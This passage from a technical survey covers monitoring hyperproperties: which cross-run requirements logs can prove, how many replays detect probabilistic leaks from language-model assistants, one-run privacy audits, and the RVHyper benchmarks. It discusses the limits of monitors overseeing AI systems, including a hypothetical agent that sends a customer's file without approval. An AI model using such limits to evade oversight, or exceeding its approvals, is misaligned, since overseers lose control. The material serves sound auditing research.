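In the satisfying extension, Runs 3 and 4 are the mirror images of Runs 1 and 2. Each run differs from its mirror image at every step, so the requirement holds. The violating extension adds no runs and sets a to true at step 3 in both logged runs. Run 1 then has no partner in which a is false at step 3, so the requirement fails regardless of what happens later.

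Both extensions start from the same log, so the log cannot settle whether the property holds. Adding more runs first does not help, because the larger log can be extended in the same two ways. The general proof follows the same pattern. For the satisfying extension, Stucki and colleagues add every conceivable run, and because R is serial, each run has a partner in that collection. For the violating extension, they bring all logged runs to the same length and give each the same next step, a v for which R(v, v) is false. No run can then be the partner of any run, including itself.

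If R lacks either property, the proof fails and the requirement is monitorable, but for uninteresting reasons. When R is reflexive, as with "the two runs agree on a", every run is its own partner and every system complies. When R is not serial, as with "for every run there is another with the same replies, and the first run contains no card number", some v has no possible partner, so a single run that reaches v proves a violation. Stucki and colleagues remark that such a requirement is not really a hyperproperty, since one run can refute it.

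The theorem applies to the messaging app. R is non-reflexive because a run with a full address book cannot be its own partner, since the partner's address book must be empty. R is serial because, whatever the app shows at a given step, an app with an empty address book could conceivably show the same. The existence version of the concealed-behavior requirement has the same structure, so no collection of logs, however large, can prove that a model meets or violates it.

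The theorem covers one "for all" followed by one "there exists", with a condition that must hold at every step. Stucki and colleagues say that it extends easily to more quantifiers and richer conditions. A year earlier, in *Monitoring Hyperproperties by Combining Static Analysis and Runtime Verification* (2018), Bonakdarpour, Sánchez and Schneider reported that virtually no "for all, there exists" requirement is monitorable, whatever the monitor observes.

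Data minimization, the principle in European data protection law that a service should collect only the data it needs, is a practical example. Stucki and colleagues treat a form field as necessary if, for any two values of the field, the other fields can be filled in so that the results differ. A lender that asks for shoe size and ignores the answer violates this requirement. If the form allows infinitely many inputs, the requirement is not monitorable. If it allows only finitely many, the requirement is monitorable by definition, but the monitor can still never report a violation. Without information about the program, the monitor can't rule out a future log in which the same application gets two different results, and such a log could supply the missing difference. Stucki and colleagues take this as a sign that the black-box definition is too weak to be useful here. A monitor with partial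 information about the program can rule out such logs and detect the lender's violation.

### Fixed and growing sets of runs

The results so far assume the unbounded sequential model, in which runs arrive one after another with no maximum number, as in ordinary customer traffic. Finkbeiner and colleagues compare this with two more restricted models. In the bounded sequential model, runs also arrive one after another, but only up to a maximum fixed in advance. A file with last month's conversations can be treated this way. In the parallel model, the monitor receives a fixed number of runs side by side, as when an auditor starts several copies of an assistant with different customer data.

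| Input model | "For all" requirements | Requirements with an alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Violation as soon as it shows; otherwise a verdict when the runs end | Verdict when the runs end, sometimes sooner |
| Bounded sequential | Violation as soon as it shows; otherwise a verdict at the maximum | Verdict at the latest when the last run ends |
| Unbounded sequential | Violation only | Usually no verdict |

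When the number of runs is fixed, say at three, "there exists a run" means "Run 1 or Run 2 or Run 3", which a monitor can check case by case. For example, a requirement might say that every run has a partner that differs from it on a at every step. If the auditor has exactly two parallel runs and a is true in both at the same step, neither can be the other's partner. The violation is final because there will be no third run. Beutner and colleagues show that even requirements about whole sets of runs, such as common knowledge, reduce to ordinary HyperLTL formulas once the number of runs is fixed.

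Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that, in the unbounded model, deciding in advance whether a formula without an alternation is monitorable is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. The same problem is also PSPACE-complete for LTL, where a formula concerns one run, so comparing runs does not put the problem in a harder class.

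*Monitoring hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the same work, states that the problem is undecidable in general when alternations are allowed, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every formula. Beutner and colleagues attribute the undecidability to the sequential model with no limit on the number of runs, and extend the result to their own richer logic. The 2018 version also states that the problem is PSPACE-complete for arbitrary formulas in the parallel and bounded models, but the journal abstract mentions that result only for formulas without an alternation.

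These results are about formulas, and an auditor rarely needs an algorithm to classify one. The privacy, fairness and concealed-behavior formulas are monitorable because a witness pair can refute each one.

### A verdict on the log is not a verdict on the system

An auditor can always get an answer by treating the runs collected so far as the whole set and checking the formula against them. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) defines runtime verification this way, as a check on a finite number of finite runs. This check gives a yes or a no even for formulas with quantifier alternation, but the answer applies to the log. Whether it also holds for the system depends on the formula's quantifiers.

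| Requirement | The closed log passes | The closed log fails |
|---|---|---|
| For all runs | System may still violate it | System violates it |
| There exists a run | System satisfies it | System may still satisfy it |
| For every run there exists another | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |

Suppose an auditor of the messaging app closes the log at 1,000 runs and finds one without a counterpart. This shows only that no counterpart is among the other 999 runs, perhaps because all the users had contacts in their address books. If all 1,000 runs have counterparts, the log passes, but run 1,001 may still leak information from the address book.

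Beutner and colleagues construct a requirement whose verdict changes twice as the log grows. It holds if every run has a different run that agrees with it on *a* at every step, or if *b* happens in some run. The log starts with two different runs in which *a* is always true, and it passes. A third run, in which *a* is never true, matches no other run, so the log now fails. A fourth run contains *b*, so the log passes again, and it will keep passing whatever runs are added. The example also shows why Bonakdarpour and colleagues wrote "virtually". The requirement contains an alternation but is still monitorable, because one run containing *b* always settles the question.

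Even a failed "for all" check needs care, because logged runs stop at different points. In the finite-run version of HyperLTL that Finkbeiner describes, a comparison ends where the shortest run ends. If one conversation has eight turns and the other five, a leak in the seventh turn goes unnoticed. Beutner and colleagues mention padding the shorter run as an alternative, but depending on the padding, the difference in length may then look like a difference in behavior. And if the requirement says that something must eventually happen, a log can fail just because the recording stopped too soon. The "system violates it" entry in the table therefore applies only to violations that no continuation could repair.

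### Choices that a single run cannot show

Some requirements concern the choices open to a system at a given moment. Computer scientists call these requirements branching-time properties, because they describe a system as a network of states, each of which may have several possible next steps. A single run follows one path through this network, so its log does not record the other paths the system could have taken.

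Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023), in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, study how much a monitor gains from observing several runs of the same system. They include systems governed by machine learning among those that nobody understands well enough to analyze through a model. They illustrate the gain with a server that can receive a query (r), service it (s), allocate memory (a) or close the connection (c). One requirement is that a server able to start by receiving a query must not also be able to start by closing the connection. Proving a violation takes two runs, one starting with r and the other with c, because each run has only one first event.

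More runs do not always help. Consider the requirement that whenever the server has received a query and is able to service it, it must not also be able to allocate memory at that point. An auditor has one run that begins with r and s and another that begins with r and a. Two quite different servers could have produced them:

- After r, the first server is in a state from which it can do either s or a. It violates the requirement.
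- After r, the second server ends up in one of two states, and nothing in the log shows which. From one it can only do s, and from the other only a. It meets the requirement.

Both servers produce exactly the same set of runs, so an auditor could not tell them apart even with a complete list of those runs. This limit is stricter than the one on hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the set of runs, so an auditor with a complete list could check whether it holds, and the only difficulty is that the list is never complete.

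Achilleos and colleagues add the assumption that some events are deterministic, meaning they always lead from a given state to the same state, or to states that behave alike. If r is deterministic, the server must have been in equivalent states after r in both runs, and the two runs prove the violation. Achilleos and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when, for example, a single thread handles all incoming queries. They also need it for the internal steps that the monitor records between the visible events.

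These assumptions determine which branching-time properties the monitors can handle. Monitoring a single run for violations covers properties built from "no such event may happen here", "and", and repetition. Monitoring multiple runs adds "or", provided only deterministic events lead up to it. The server requirement needs this "or" because after r, either s or a must be impossible. Achilleos and colleagues prove that their monitors can handle every property in this extended class and no others, apart from rewordings of these.

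Here, "can handle" means that the monitor reports only real violations and that every violating system could produce some set of runs that leads to a report. The system may never produce those runs. The monitor cannot steer the server toward the choice it has not yet seen, so an auditor may wait indefinitely for the second run.

The wording of a property gives the minimum number of runs needed. If the alternatives joined by "or" begin with different events, each "or" adds one run. If properties are joined by "and", the one that needs fewer runs sets the minimum. The server requirement has one "or", so it needs at least two runs. The wording does not give a maximum. Achilleos and colleagues discuss the rule that if a server can allocate memory, it cannot also close the connection. The rule applies again after every serviced query. Two runs are enough to catch one faulty server, another takes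 three, and a third takes four because its fault appears only after two serviced queries.

No set of runs, however large, can refute "the server can close the connection", because a server that has never closed it in the log might do so next time. "There exists" requirements are impossible to refute for the same reason.

Whether the evidence is conclusive also depends on what the log records. In one of Achilleos and colleagues' examples, a server answers a query after sending start signals to two internal components, one that allocates memory and one that closes the connection. Two runs are enough to prove that both actions were possible after the same answer, provided the log shows which component received each signal. If each signal is recorded only as "internal message", the same two runs are not enough, because the monitor can't tell whether the server reached equivalent states.

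The same problem arises with AI agents. Suppose an agent that has read a customer's file and can ask for approval to send it must not also be able to send it without approval. In one logged run, the agent reads the file and asks for approval. In another, it reads the file and sends it without asking. If the log records only "read file" before each of these actions, the agent may have been in different situations. The file may have changed, an earlier message may have given permission, or the operator may have updated the model. To treat the two actions as choices available at the same point, the auditor needs a record of everything the agent's next step could depend on, including the full context, tool results, stored memory and model version.

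## Proofs about systems that answer at random: how many runs are needed

Logs 1 and 2 of the pricing example prove a violation only if the assistant is deterministic, but most language models pick their words partly at random. Xu adds that request batching and small numerical differences on the server can also change the wording between runs. A rule that flags every difference between two runs therefore raises a false alarm whenever two harmless runs differ, which is almost always the case for a model that rephrases freely.

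For such a system, the requirement is instead that B's data must not affect the probabilities. Write Q_h for the distribution of A's answers when B's data are h:

`Q_h = Q_h′ for all h and h′`

If the assistant suggests $280 in 30% of runs when B charges $300, it must also do so in 30% of runs when B charges $600. This requirement is called probabilistic noninterference.

A leak that changes only how likely each answer is has no witness pair, and no larger set of runs can prove it either. Xu's proof assumes that every answer possible with one value of B's data is also possible with the other. For example, a log might contain 100 answers of $280 while B's price is $300, and 100 answers of $580 while it is $600. An assistant that ignores B and chooses between the two figures by tossing a fair coin would produce this log with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. Because that probability is not zero, the log is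 overwhelming evidence of a leak but not a proof. Pandey and colleagues likewise conclude that no finite sample settles the question with certainty. An auditor can only ask how many runs make the risk of error small enough.

### The most that one run can reveal

Even one run carries some evidence, and Xu gives an exact limit on how much. Let P₀ be the distribution of logs from a compliant system and P₁ the distribution from a violating one. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₀, P₁), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of clean cases passed. The limit follows in three steps:

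1. Let A be the set of logs that the monitor approves. The monitor passes a share P₀(A) of the clean runs and catches a share 1 − P₁(A) of the violating ones.
2. Its balanced accuracy is the average of these, which equals ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].
3. By definition, the difference in brackets is at most the total variation distance.

`balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)`

A monitor reaches this bound if it approves exactly the logs that are more likely to come from the compliant system. Randomizing the monitor does not help, because a randomized monitor is a mixture of deterministic monitors that each obey the bound. Xu notes that the bound is classical and that using it as a benchmark for monitors is new.

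The scheduling assistant illustrates the distances. An honest assistant flips a fair coin to choose between slots 10 and 11. Its user has an interview on half of all days, and the log records only the assistant's message.

| Behavior of the leaking assistant | Distance from the honest one | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Offers slot 11 on interview days and slot 10 on other days | 0 | 50% |
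| Offers slot 11 nine times out of ten on interview days, and tosses a fair coin on other days | 0.2 | 60% |
| Always states why a slot is busy, which the honest assistant never does | 1 | 100% |

The first assistant leaks the most through its choice of slot, but it offers each slot half the time, as the honest one does. If the log also recorded whether there was an interview, the distance would rise to 0.5 and the limit to 75%. The distance for the second assistant would stay at 0.2.

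Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to leaks and clean runs, although leaks may be rare. In the second row, a monitor that flags every offer of slot 11 reaches 60%, because it flags 70% of the leaking assistant's runs and half of the honest one's. If one run in a thousand comes from the leaking assistant, this monitor raises about 700 false alarms for each correct one.

A monitor may also score below the limit. Xu divides its shortfall from 100% into three parts: what no monitor could avoid, what this kind of monitor loses because it lacks background knowledge, and what it loses by using its knowledge poorly. Suppose the distance is 0.5 and a monitor scores 60%. The limit is 75%, so 25 points are unavoidable. If the best monitor with the same knowledge would score 70%, another 5 points are lost to missing knowledge and 10 to poor use of the knowledge it has. Xu's experiments measure these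 losses in language models that act as monitors.

Xu also warns against confusing the bound with the older impossibility proof, which shows only that a compliant and a violating system can produce the same log. The bound concerns two specific systems and how often each produces each log. A monitor that scores 95% on a benchmark does not refute the impossibility proof, because the score depends on how far apart that benchmark's clean and violating runs are. One run perfectly separates the two assistants in the last row of the table, but it still does not prove a violation, because a compliant third assistant might mention an interview to everyone. The impossibility proof implies that some compliant and violating systems are at distance 0, and an auditor with one log cannot tell whether the system under audit belongs to such a pair.

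### Replays needed to detect a small difference

Suppose an auditor can replay A's question as often as needed, with B's price at $300 in one condition and $600 in the other, and records only whether the assistant suggests less than $300. Xu proves that distinguishing no difference in the probability of that suggestion from a difference of at least ε takes on the order of 1/ε² replays per condition.

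For the lower limit, Xu compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε. After k tosses, the distance between the two distributions of results is at most about ε√k. The bound on balanced accuracy applies here because the whole batch of tosses counts as one observation. Keeping both kinds of error below one third requires a distance of more than one third, which takes at least 11 tosses when ε = 0.1. For the upper limit, the auditor can estimate the frequency in each condition and report a leak if the estimates differ by more than ε/2. This works once k is a large enough multiple of 1/ε².

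For ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100, which gives only the scale of the number of runs needed. Suppose an assistant suggests less than $300 in 50% of runs in one condition and 60% in the other. With 100 replays per condition and an alarm at a gap of more than 5 percentage points, the auditor misses this leak about a quarter of the time and wrongly accuses an honest assistant more than 40% of the time. With about 770 replays per condition, false alarms fall to 5% and misses to 2.5%. Detecting a difference of one percentage point as reliably would take a hundred times as many replays, about 77,000 per condition. If the assistant is deterministic, one replay per condition is enough, and the two replays form the original witness pair.

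These numbers are for a yes-or-no observation. When the answer can take n values and the auditor doesn't know how a clean system would distribute them, the number of replays grows, according to a known result that Xu cites, like the larger of

`n^(2/3) / ε^(4/3)   and   n^(1/2) / ε²`

For ε = 0.1 and ignoring constant factors, the test needs about 10,000 replays if there are 10,000 possible answers, and over 200,000 if there are a million. A language model can write far more than a million different paragraphs. It is therefore feasible to test whether a stated price depends on B, but not whether anything at all in the answer does.

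### Which parts of an answer to compare

An auditor therefore has to choose which parts of an answer, or channels, to compare, such as the price, the delivery date or the greeting. Xu calls this choice a projection. Comparing only a few channels misses leaks in the others, but comparing many causes false alarms when something harmless changes.

Xu's projection theorem gives this trade-off exactly for a monitor that compares two runs and flags the pair if any channel in a chosen set S differs. A leak appears in exactly one channel, which is channel j with probability p_j. Each channel also changes harmlessly with probability q_j, independently of the others. Let P_S be the sum of p_j over the channels in S, and let β_S be the product of 1 − q_j over the same channels, which is the probability that none of them changes harmlessly.

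A clean pair passes with probability β_S. A leak escapes only if it is outside S and nothing in S happens to change, which has probability (1 − P_S)β_S. Averaging the share of clean pairs passed and the share of leaks caught gives:

`balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + P_S β_S)`

With ten channels, a 10% chance of harmless change in each, and leaks equally likely in all of them, the results are:

| Channels compared | Clean pairs flagged | Leaks caught | Balanced accuracy |
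|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 19.0% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| 9 | 61.3% | 96.1% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 100% | 67.4% |

The best possible score is about 67%, even though the monitor has a second run, which a single log does not provide. Nine and ten channels tie because adding a channel helps only when p_j(1 − q_j)/q_j is greater than P_S, and for the tenth channel both equal 0.9.

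The best number of channels to compare depends only on how often they change harmlessly, not on how many the answer has. With 100 channels instead of ten, comparing nine or ten is still best, but this covers at most a tenth of the possible leaks, and the score falls to 51.7%. Xu concludes that an overseer should try to reduce harmless variation. If the monitor compares the meaning of each part instead of its wording and the chance of harmless change drops to 1%, comparing all ten channels gives a score of 95%.

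The theorem covers only monitors that flag any difference within the chosen set. A monitor that counts differences can do better under the same assumptions. With 100 channels, about ten change harmlessly in a typical clean pair, and flagging pairs with more than ten changes gives about 56% instead of 51.7%. That is still poor, but it shows that part of the decline comes from flagging any difference. The independence assumption also matters, because a model that rewrites one sentence often rewrites the next one to fit.

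### Checking formulas by sampling

Probabilistic noninterference is one of many requirements on how the probabilities of runs compare. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, introduce a logic for writing such requirements and a tool, SVHyper, that tests them by sampling. Where HyperLTL has "for all runs" and "there exists a run", their logic has the minimum, maximum and average over runs. Consider a program with a secret bit h and an output that is 0 or 1. One of their tests compares the two averages

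`| E(z, given h = 0) − E(z, given h = 1) |`

where z is 1 if a run ends with output 0, and 0 otherwise. The average of z is the probability of output 0, so the expression measures how much that probability depends on the secret. A second test does the same for output 1.

For averages, the tool can calculate the number of runs in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one. To estimate one probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of a larger error, it needs

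`N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)`

Here too, the number of runs needed grows with 1/ε². Estimating the difference above with 95% confidence takes 8,122 runs to get within 0.05 and 203,008 to get within 0.01, which is 25 times as many runs for five times the precision. On a program whose ten threads run for different lengths of time depending on the secret, the two sample sizes gave estimates of 0.118 and 0.111, so the smaller one was enough to find the leak. A simulated program can produce 8,122 runs in a tenth of a second, but anyone auditing a language model has to pay for each run.

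The tool for HyperPCTL*, an earlier probabilistic logic, needs fewer runs than SVHyper because it only decides whether a difference exceeds a threshold. SVHyper also estimates the size of the difference, which makes its margin of error visible. Ahmadian and Torfah tested GabFeed, a chat server whose response time reveals information about its secret key. They compared the server's probability of finishing within a set number of steps under two different keys. At 100 steps the probabilities differed by 0.248, which is clearly a leak. At 150 steps they differed by 0.011, which Ahmadian and Torfah also count as a breach of the 0.01 limit, but the estimate has a tolerance of 0.01, so the true difference could be as small as 0.001.

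Average leakage can be low even when one secret leaks far more than the others, so some requirements concern the worst case. Any sample may miss the worst case, so SVHyper extrapolates from the most extreme values in the sample. This method assumes that the extremes follow a regular pattern, and it needs many samples. Estimating how much power consumption reveals about the key in a simulated chip took 1.5 million samples for an 8-bit register and 341 million for a 16-bit one.

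If each check has a yes-or-no result, there are no extremes to extrapolate from, and the tool searches for a violation. One violation ends the search, so the number of runs grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². After 59 random runs without a violation, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that violations make up less than 5% of runs. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 runs. But rarer violations can go unnoticed. Ahmadian and Torfah tested a circuit that controls communication between chips, in which some information flows by design. MCHyper, which analyzes the whole circuit, reported this flow as a violation of noninterference. SVHyper drew 90,000 samples with a tolerance of 0.05 and reported that noninterference held.

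SVHyper must also obtain runs with the right inputs. If it cannot set the inputs directly, it generates runs and discards those that do not fit. An auditor of ordinary traffic must likewise discard every conversation in which A asked something else. Estimates of group fairness from one stream of decisions avoid this problem because they compare averages rather than matched pairs.

### Many trials in one training run

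Replaying a question to a language model takes little compute compared with retraining it. Privacy in training also depends on how runs compare, but each run is a complete training process. Differential privacy, the standard guarantee, limits how much one person's data can affect the result. In its simplest form, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^λ. The symbol λ replaces the usual ε here to avoid confusion with the differences above. A smaller λ means more privacy. Engineers usually prove an upper limit on λ, but the proof may contain a mistake, or the code may not match it.

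The classic way to check is to train hundreds or thousands of models, some with a particular record and some without, and compare them. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to get by with one:

1. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The developer trains the model once.
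3. The auditor gives each canary a score for how strongly the model seems to have learned it. *Detectability without Interference* (2026), a study of canary design, uses the model's error on the record, since a low error suggests that the record was in the training data.
4. The auditor guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, makes no guess about the rest, and checks the guesses against the coins.

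If training meets the guarantee, each guess is right with probability at most e^λ/(e^λ + 1), which is 50% for λ = 0, 73% for λ = 1 and 98% for λ = 4. This agrees with the bound on balanced accuracy, because the guarantee limits the total variation distance between "included" and "excluded" to (e^λ − 1)/(e^λ + 1).

All the guesses come from one model, so they are not independent trials, though earlier researchers had treated them as independent without proof. Steinke and colleagues consider the coins one at a time. The guarantee limits the chance of guessing each coin correctly to the same percentage, even for someone who knows the finished model and the results of all earlier coins. A high number of correct guesses is therefore no more likely than the same number of heads from a coin that lands heads that percentage of the time. If a developer claims that e^λ is at most 3, each guess should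 be right at most 75% of the time, and 83 correct guesses out of 100 would contradict the claim with 95% confidence.

Steinke and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, with 5,000 canaries. They audited DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, which limits each record's influence on every update and adds random noise. For proven upper limits on λ of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audits gave lower limits of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At the weakest privacy setting, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. An audit like this can expose a false guarantee if the lower limit exceeds the claimed upper limit, but it cannot confirm a guarantee, because a low figure may only mean that the auditor guessed badly.

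These results depended on the auditor being able to insert artificial updates into training and see every intermediate version of the model. With ordinary images and only the final model, the audits were much weaker. A small set of canaries gave too little evidence, while a large set exceeded what the model could memorize. Adding ordinary training data weakened the results further. *UniAud* (2025) warns that audits with this limited access may understate the risk.

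The trials come from the coins, not the length of the run. An ordinary training log, however detailed, contains no such experiment, and nobody can add the coins after training.

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) examines how close a one-run audit can get to the true value of λ. It begins with three simple algorithms that offer no privacy, so λ is infinite and a perfect audit would guess every coin correctly.

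| Algorithm | What it releases | Best share of correct guesses in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Name and Shame | One record, chosen at random | Close to 50% when the auditor must make many guesses |
| All or Nothing | The whole dataset with probability p, otherwise nothing | 50% plus half of p |
| XOR | Whether the number of 1s in a list of bits is odd or even | 50% for more than two bits |

Name and Shame exposes one person completely but reveals nothing about the others. All or Nothing fails disastrously only occasionally, so a single run will probably miss the failure. With XOR, an attacker who knows every bit except one can work out the last, and differential privacy is meant to stop such an attacker. The one-run auditor has randomized all the bits at once and knows none of them, a problem Keinan and colleagues call interference.

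They prove that these are the only three sources of the gap. As the auditor adds canaries, a one-run audit approaches the true λ if and only if the number of canaries exposed to nearly the full λ grows without limit. Algorithms that process each record separately meet this condition. For example, if a survey program randomly flips some people's answers before publishing them and treats everyone alike, one run on a thousand people repeats the same experiment a thousand times.

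Two other studies use information theory and hypothesis testing. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin as a bit sent through a noisy channel and derives conditions under which a one-run audit can or cannot work. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports close lower limits for several common private algorithms and names dependence between the trials as the main technical difficulty. Its results are compatible with the three counterexamples, which rule out a one-run audit that is accurate for every algorithm but not one that is accurate for many.

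Interference occurs in DP-SGD because each update adds together the effects of many records. An auditor with full access can avoid this by giving each canary its own coordinate (one of the numbers that make up the model), but that limits the number of canaries. Keinan and colleagues found that some sharing of coordinates helps. In a small test with 1,000 coordinates and λ set to 2, the average lower limit was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight. With too many canaries per coordinate, the interference outweighed the benefit of the extra guesses.

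Their other remedy is to tell the auditor the true result of each coin after guessing it. If several canaries share a coordinate, the auditor can then subtract the known ones before guessing the next. Keinan and colleagues prove that this adaptive audit remains valid. In a simplified version of DP-SGD with a single update, the ordinary audit got worse beyond five canaries per coordinate, while the adaptive one kept improving.

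## Benchmarks of monitors that compare stored runs

A cross-run monitor compares each new run with earlier ones and reports any combination that violates the requirement. It can use only the runs in the log, whereas the one-run privacy audits build their trials into the training process. Computer scientists have built and timed several cross-run monitors, mostly for deterministic systems, where a single pair of runs can prove a leak.

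### Comparing runs two at a time

Hahn, in *Algorithms for Monitoring Hyperproperties*, calls the most direct method combinatorial, because it goes through combinations of runs. The best-known example is RVHyper, a program by Finkbeiner and colleagues. Take the step-by-step version of the privacy requirement, where i is what A supplies and o is what A sees:

`∀π. ∀π′. (o_π = o_π′) W (i_π ≠ i_π′)`

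W means "weak until". The left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. Two runs must therefore give A the same outputs until A's inputs first differ. The monitor checks this in four steps:

1. Before any runs arrive, it turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads two runs side by side. This one has two states. It starts in "comparing" and moves to "released" as soon as A's inputs differ, after which it accepts anything. If the outputs differ while it is "comparing" and the inputs still match, it has no permitted move.
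2. When a new run starts, the monitor starts one copy of the automaton for each pair made up of the new run and a stored one.
3. With each new event, every copy advances by one step.
4. If a copy has no permitted move, the monitor stops and returns that pair of runs. Otherwise it stores the new run and waits for the next.

Suppose A asks the pricing assistant two questions in each of three runs, and B's stored fee for rush jobs changes before Run 3.

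| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logo price? "$280" | Logo price? "$280" | Logo price? "$280" |
| 2 | Rush fee? "$50" | Website price? "$900" | Rush fee? "$90" |

The monitor stores Run 1, since there is no earlier run to compare it with. When Run 2 arrives, the monitor starts one copy of the automaton, for Runs 1 and 2. This copy stays in "comparing" at step 1 and moves to "released" at step 2, because the questions at that step differ. When Run 3 arrives, the monitor starts two more copies. The copy for Runs 2 and 3 also ends in "released". The copy for Runs 1 and 3 reads the same two questions but different answers to the second, so it has no permitted move. The monitor returns Runs 1 and 3 as a witness pair, and the auditor can look for what else changed between them.

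An ordinary monitor can discard a run once it has checked it. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* points out that a cross-run monitor generally can't, because any stored run may conflict with a later one. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n runs, which is 499,500 for a thousand runs and about 500 billion for a million. If the formula compares three runs at a time, the number of combinations grows with n³.

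### Cutting the number of comparisons

A monitor that knew nothing about the requirement would start nine copies for the three runs above, one for each ordered pair, including each run paired with itself. RVHyper avoids many of these by first testing the formula for three properties:

- **Reflexivity.** A run never violates the requirement when compared with itself. The monitor can skip those comparisons, which leaves six copies.
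- **Symmetry.** The order of the two runs makes no difference. Comparing Run 1 with Run 3 also settles Run 3 with Run 1, which leaves three copies.
- **Transitivity.** If Run 1 passes with Run 2, and Run 2 passes with Run 3, then Run 1 passes with Run 3.

The requirement that any two runs agree on *a* at every step has all three properties, so the monitor can keep the first run and compare every later one with it. A thousand runs then need 999 comparisons, and memory use does not grow with the number of runs.

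The privacy requirement is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. In the example, Run 2 passes when compared with either Run 1 or Run 3, because its second question differs from theirs, but Runs 1 and 3 fail when compared with each other. A monitor that stored only Run 2 for comparison would have missed the leak.

RVHyper uses another program, EAHyper, for these tests. EAHyper searches for runs that would violate the property, and if no such runs can exist, the formula has the property. Each test that Finkbeiner and colleagues ran took less than a second, and each is needed only once, before monitoring starts.

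The monitor can also drop stored runs that have become redundant. Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate this with a website for managing conference submissions. When an author submits a paper, every member of the program committee must see it at the next step, and all members must see the same thing. One author submits a paper at step 2, and another submits papers at steps 2 and 3. Any committee member's run that is compatible with the second author's run is also compatible with the first author's. The second author's run therefore dominates the first author's, which the monitor can delete.

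A committee member's run may then dominate both authors' runs. If it records the papers arriving on time, every later committee run has to match it and so must record this too. The monitor can then delete both authors' runs and keep only the committee member's.

Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that a monitor that deletes dominated runs reaches the same verdict as one that keeps every run, and that it can still return actual runs as evidence. But it may not find every violating pair, so an auditor who wants to notify all the customers affected by a leak would have to go back to the full log.

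How much memory this saves depends on the requirement. Finkbeiner and colleagues generated 100,000 random runs and required that if two runs had the same inputs for the first n steps, their outputs match for the first n + 3 steps. Lowering n makes the requirement stricter, and at low values the monitor could delete most of the runs. If the requirement is instead that runs that agree on p must also agree on q, the monitor has to store every p that has occurred, along with its q. The privacy requirement has this form, with A's questions as p and the answers as q, so each new question takes up more memory.

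The last saving comes from storing runs in a prefix tree, where runs share a branch until they differ. For example, two runs might both record a machine as "on" for a hundred steps, after which one records "off" and the other "on". Without a tree, a monitor needs four copies of the automaton from the start, one for each ordered pair of runs, including each run paired with itself. With a tree, it needs one copy for the first hundred steps and splits it only when the runs diverge.

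### RVHyper on circuits

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested the effect of the tree using simulated circuits. The monitor checked whether a given input of a circuit influences a given output. This is the privacy requirement again, with that input as the secret and all the others as public. The researchers fed the circuits random inputs, passed the resulting runs to the monitor one after another, and repeated each test ten times with different random runs. The table shows averages for the versions without the tree (v1) and with it (v2).

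| Circuit | Runs | Copies, v1 | Copies, v2 | Time, v1 | Time, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR2 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 127 | 16.9 s | 1.6 s |
| Multiplexer without a leak | 1,000 | 499,500 | 32 | 14.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Multiplexer with a leak | 82 | 3,704 | 1,913 | 0.14 s | 0.03 s |
| Counter, first test | 1,636 | 1,659,446 | 2 | 28.7 s | 0.37 s |
| Counter, second test | 1,142 | 887,902 | 22,341 | 15.6 s | 0.25 s |

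XOR2 is a circuit in which each output bit depends only on the two input bits in the same position. The first version made 499,500 copies, which is the number of pairs among 1,000 runs, so it already used symmetry and reflexivity. The tree reduced the number of copies to 127. This drop is so large partly because the runs were only five events long and many began alike.

The number of copies fell by a factor of almost 4,000, but the running time fell by a factor of only about ten. Among the counter tests, the test that ended with 22,341 copies ran faster than the test that ended with two. The number of copies is therefore a poor predictor of running time when the tree is used, presumably because reading the runs and maintaining the tree also take time.

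Finkbeiner and colleagues also monitored an encoder, which translates bit sequences into a code, on 500 parallel runs of 30 events each. They varied the chance that any bit differed from a common pattern between one in 10,000 and one in two. The tree made a large difference as long as the runs were likely to begin alike, while the tests for symmetry and the other properties helped throughout. The tree is hard to combine with the deletion of dominated runs, a problem they left for later work.

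### Logs stored as trees and graphs

A prefix tree also makes it possible to state how hard a stored log is to check as it grows. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* compares trees with acyclic graphs, which merge common endings as well as common beginnings. The results below are for a fixed formula.

| Requirement | Log stored as a tree | Log stored as an acyclic graph |
|---|---|---|
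| For all runs | L-complete | NL-complete |
| For all runs there exists another | L-complete | coNP-complete |
| No limit on alternations | L-complete | PSPACE-complete |

L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size. For a tree, the checker needs only a few counters to record which runs it is comparing and how far it has read. Doubling the size of the log adds about one bit to each counter. This result bounds only memory, and the checker may still have to go through every pair of runs. If the formula has a fixed number of quantifiers, and they are all "for all" or all "there exists", many processors can share that work efficiently.

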